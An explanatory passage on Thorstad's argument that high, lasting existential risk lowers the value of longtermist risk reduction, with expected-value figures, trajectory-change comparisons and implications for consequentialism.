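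Shulman and Thornley estimate that spending $400 billion would lower the chance of an existential catastrophe over a decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. If every such catastrophe killed all eight billion people, the spending would save eight million lives in expectation, at $50,000 each. That is a bargain for the American government, which will pay about $10 million to prevent a death. But it is ten times what it costs to save a life from malaria, so an impartial donor who cared only about people alive today would fund malaria prevention instead.

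For people alive today, a higher risk makes reducing it more valuable. Cutting the risk by a tenth saves 160 million of them in expectation if this century's risk is 20%, but only 1.6 million if it is 0.2%. The headline of Vanderbilt University's news item about Thorstad's work, *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023), fits only the argument from future generations. Someone trying to persuade voters to protect themselves can still point out that the danger is high.

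Longtermists could also try to improve the future instead of prolonging it, for instance by spreading better values or institutions. High lasting risk makes this work less valuable too. In the Simple Model, a project that made every century 10% better for as long as humanity survived would be worth a tenth of the future's total value. That is about 100v if risk is 0.1% per century, but only 0.4v if it is 20%. Even 0.4v is four times the value of a 10% cut in this century's risk, so pessimists who don't expect risk to fall sharply may have reason to prefer such work if it is equally feasible. But most improvements would fade or happen anyway, and at 20% risk a project whose effects lasted only one century would be worth just 0.08v.

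In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad makes the same point about saving money for later generations, who may never exist to spend it. He thinks this should reassure consequentialists, who hold that people ought to do whatever has the best results. Critics already complain that consequentialism requires people to give up too much for the world's poor. If most of the value lay in the far future, consequentialism might require them to neglect the poor as well. If risk is high and stays high, it would more often require them to spend their money on people alive today.
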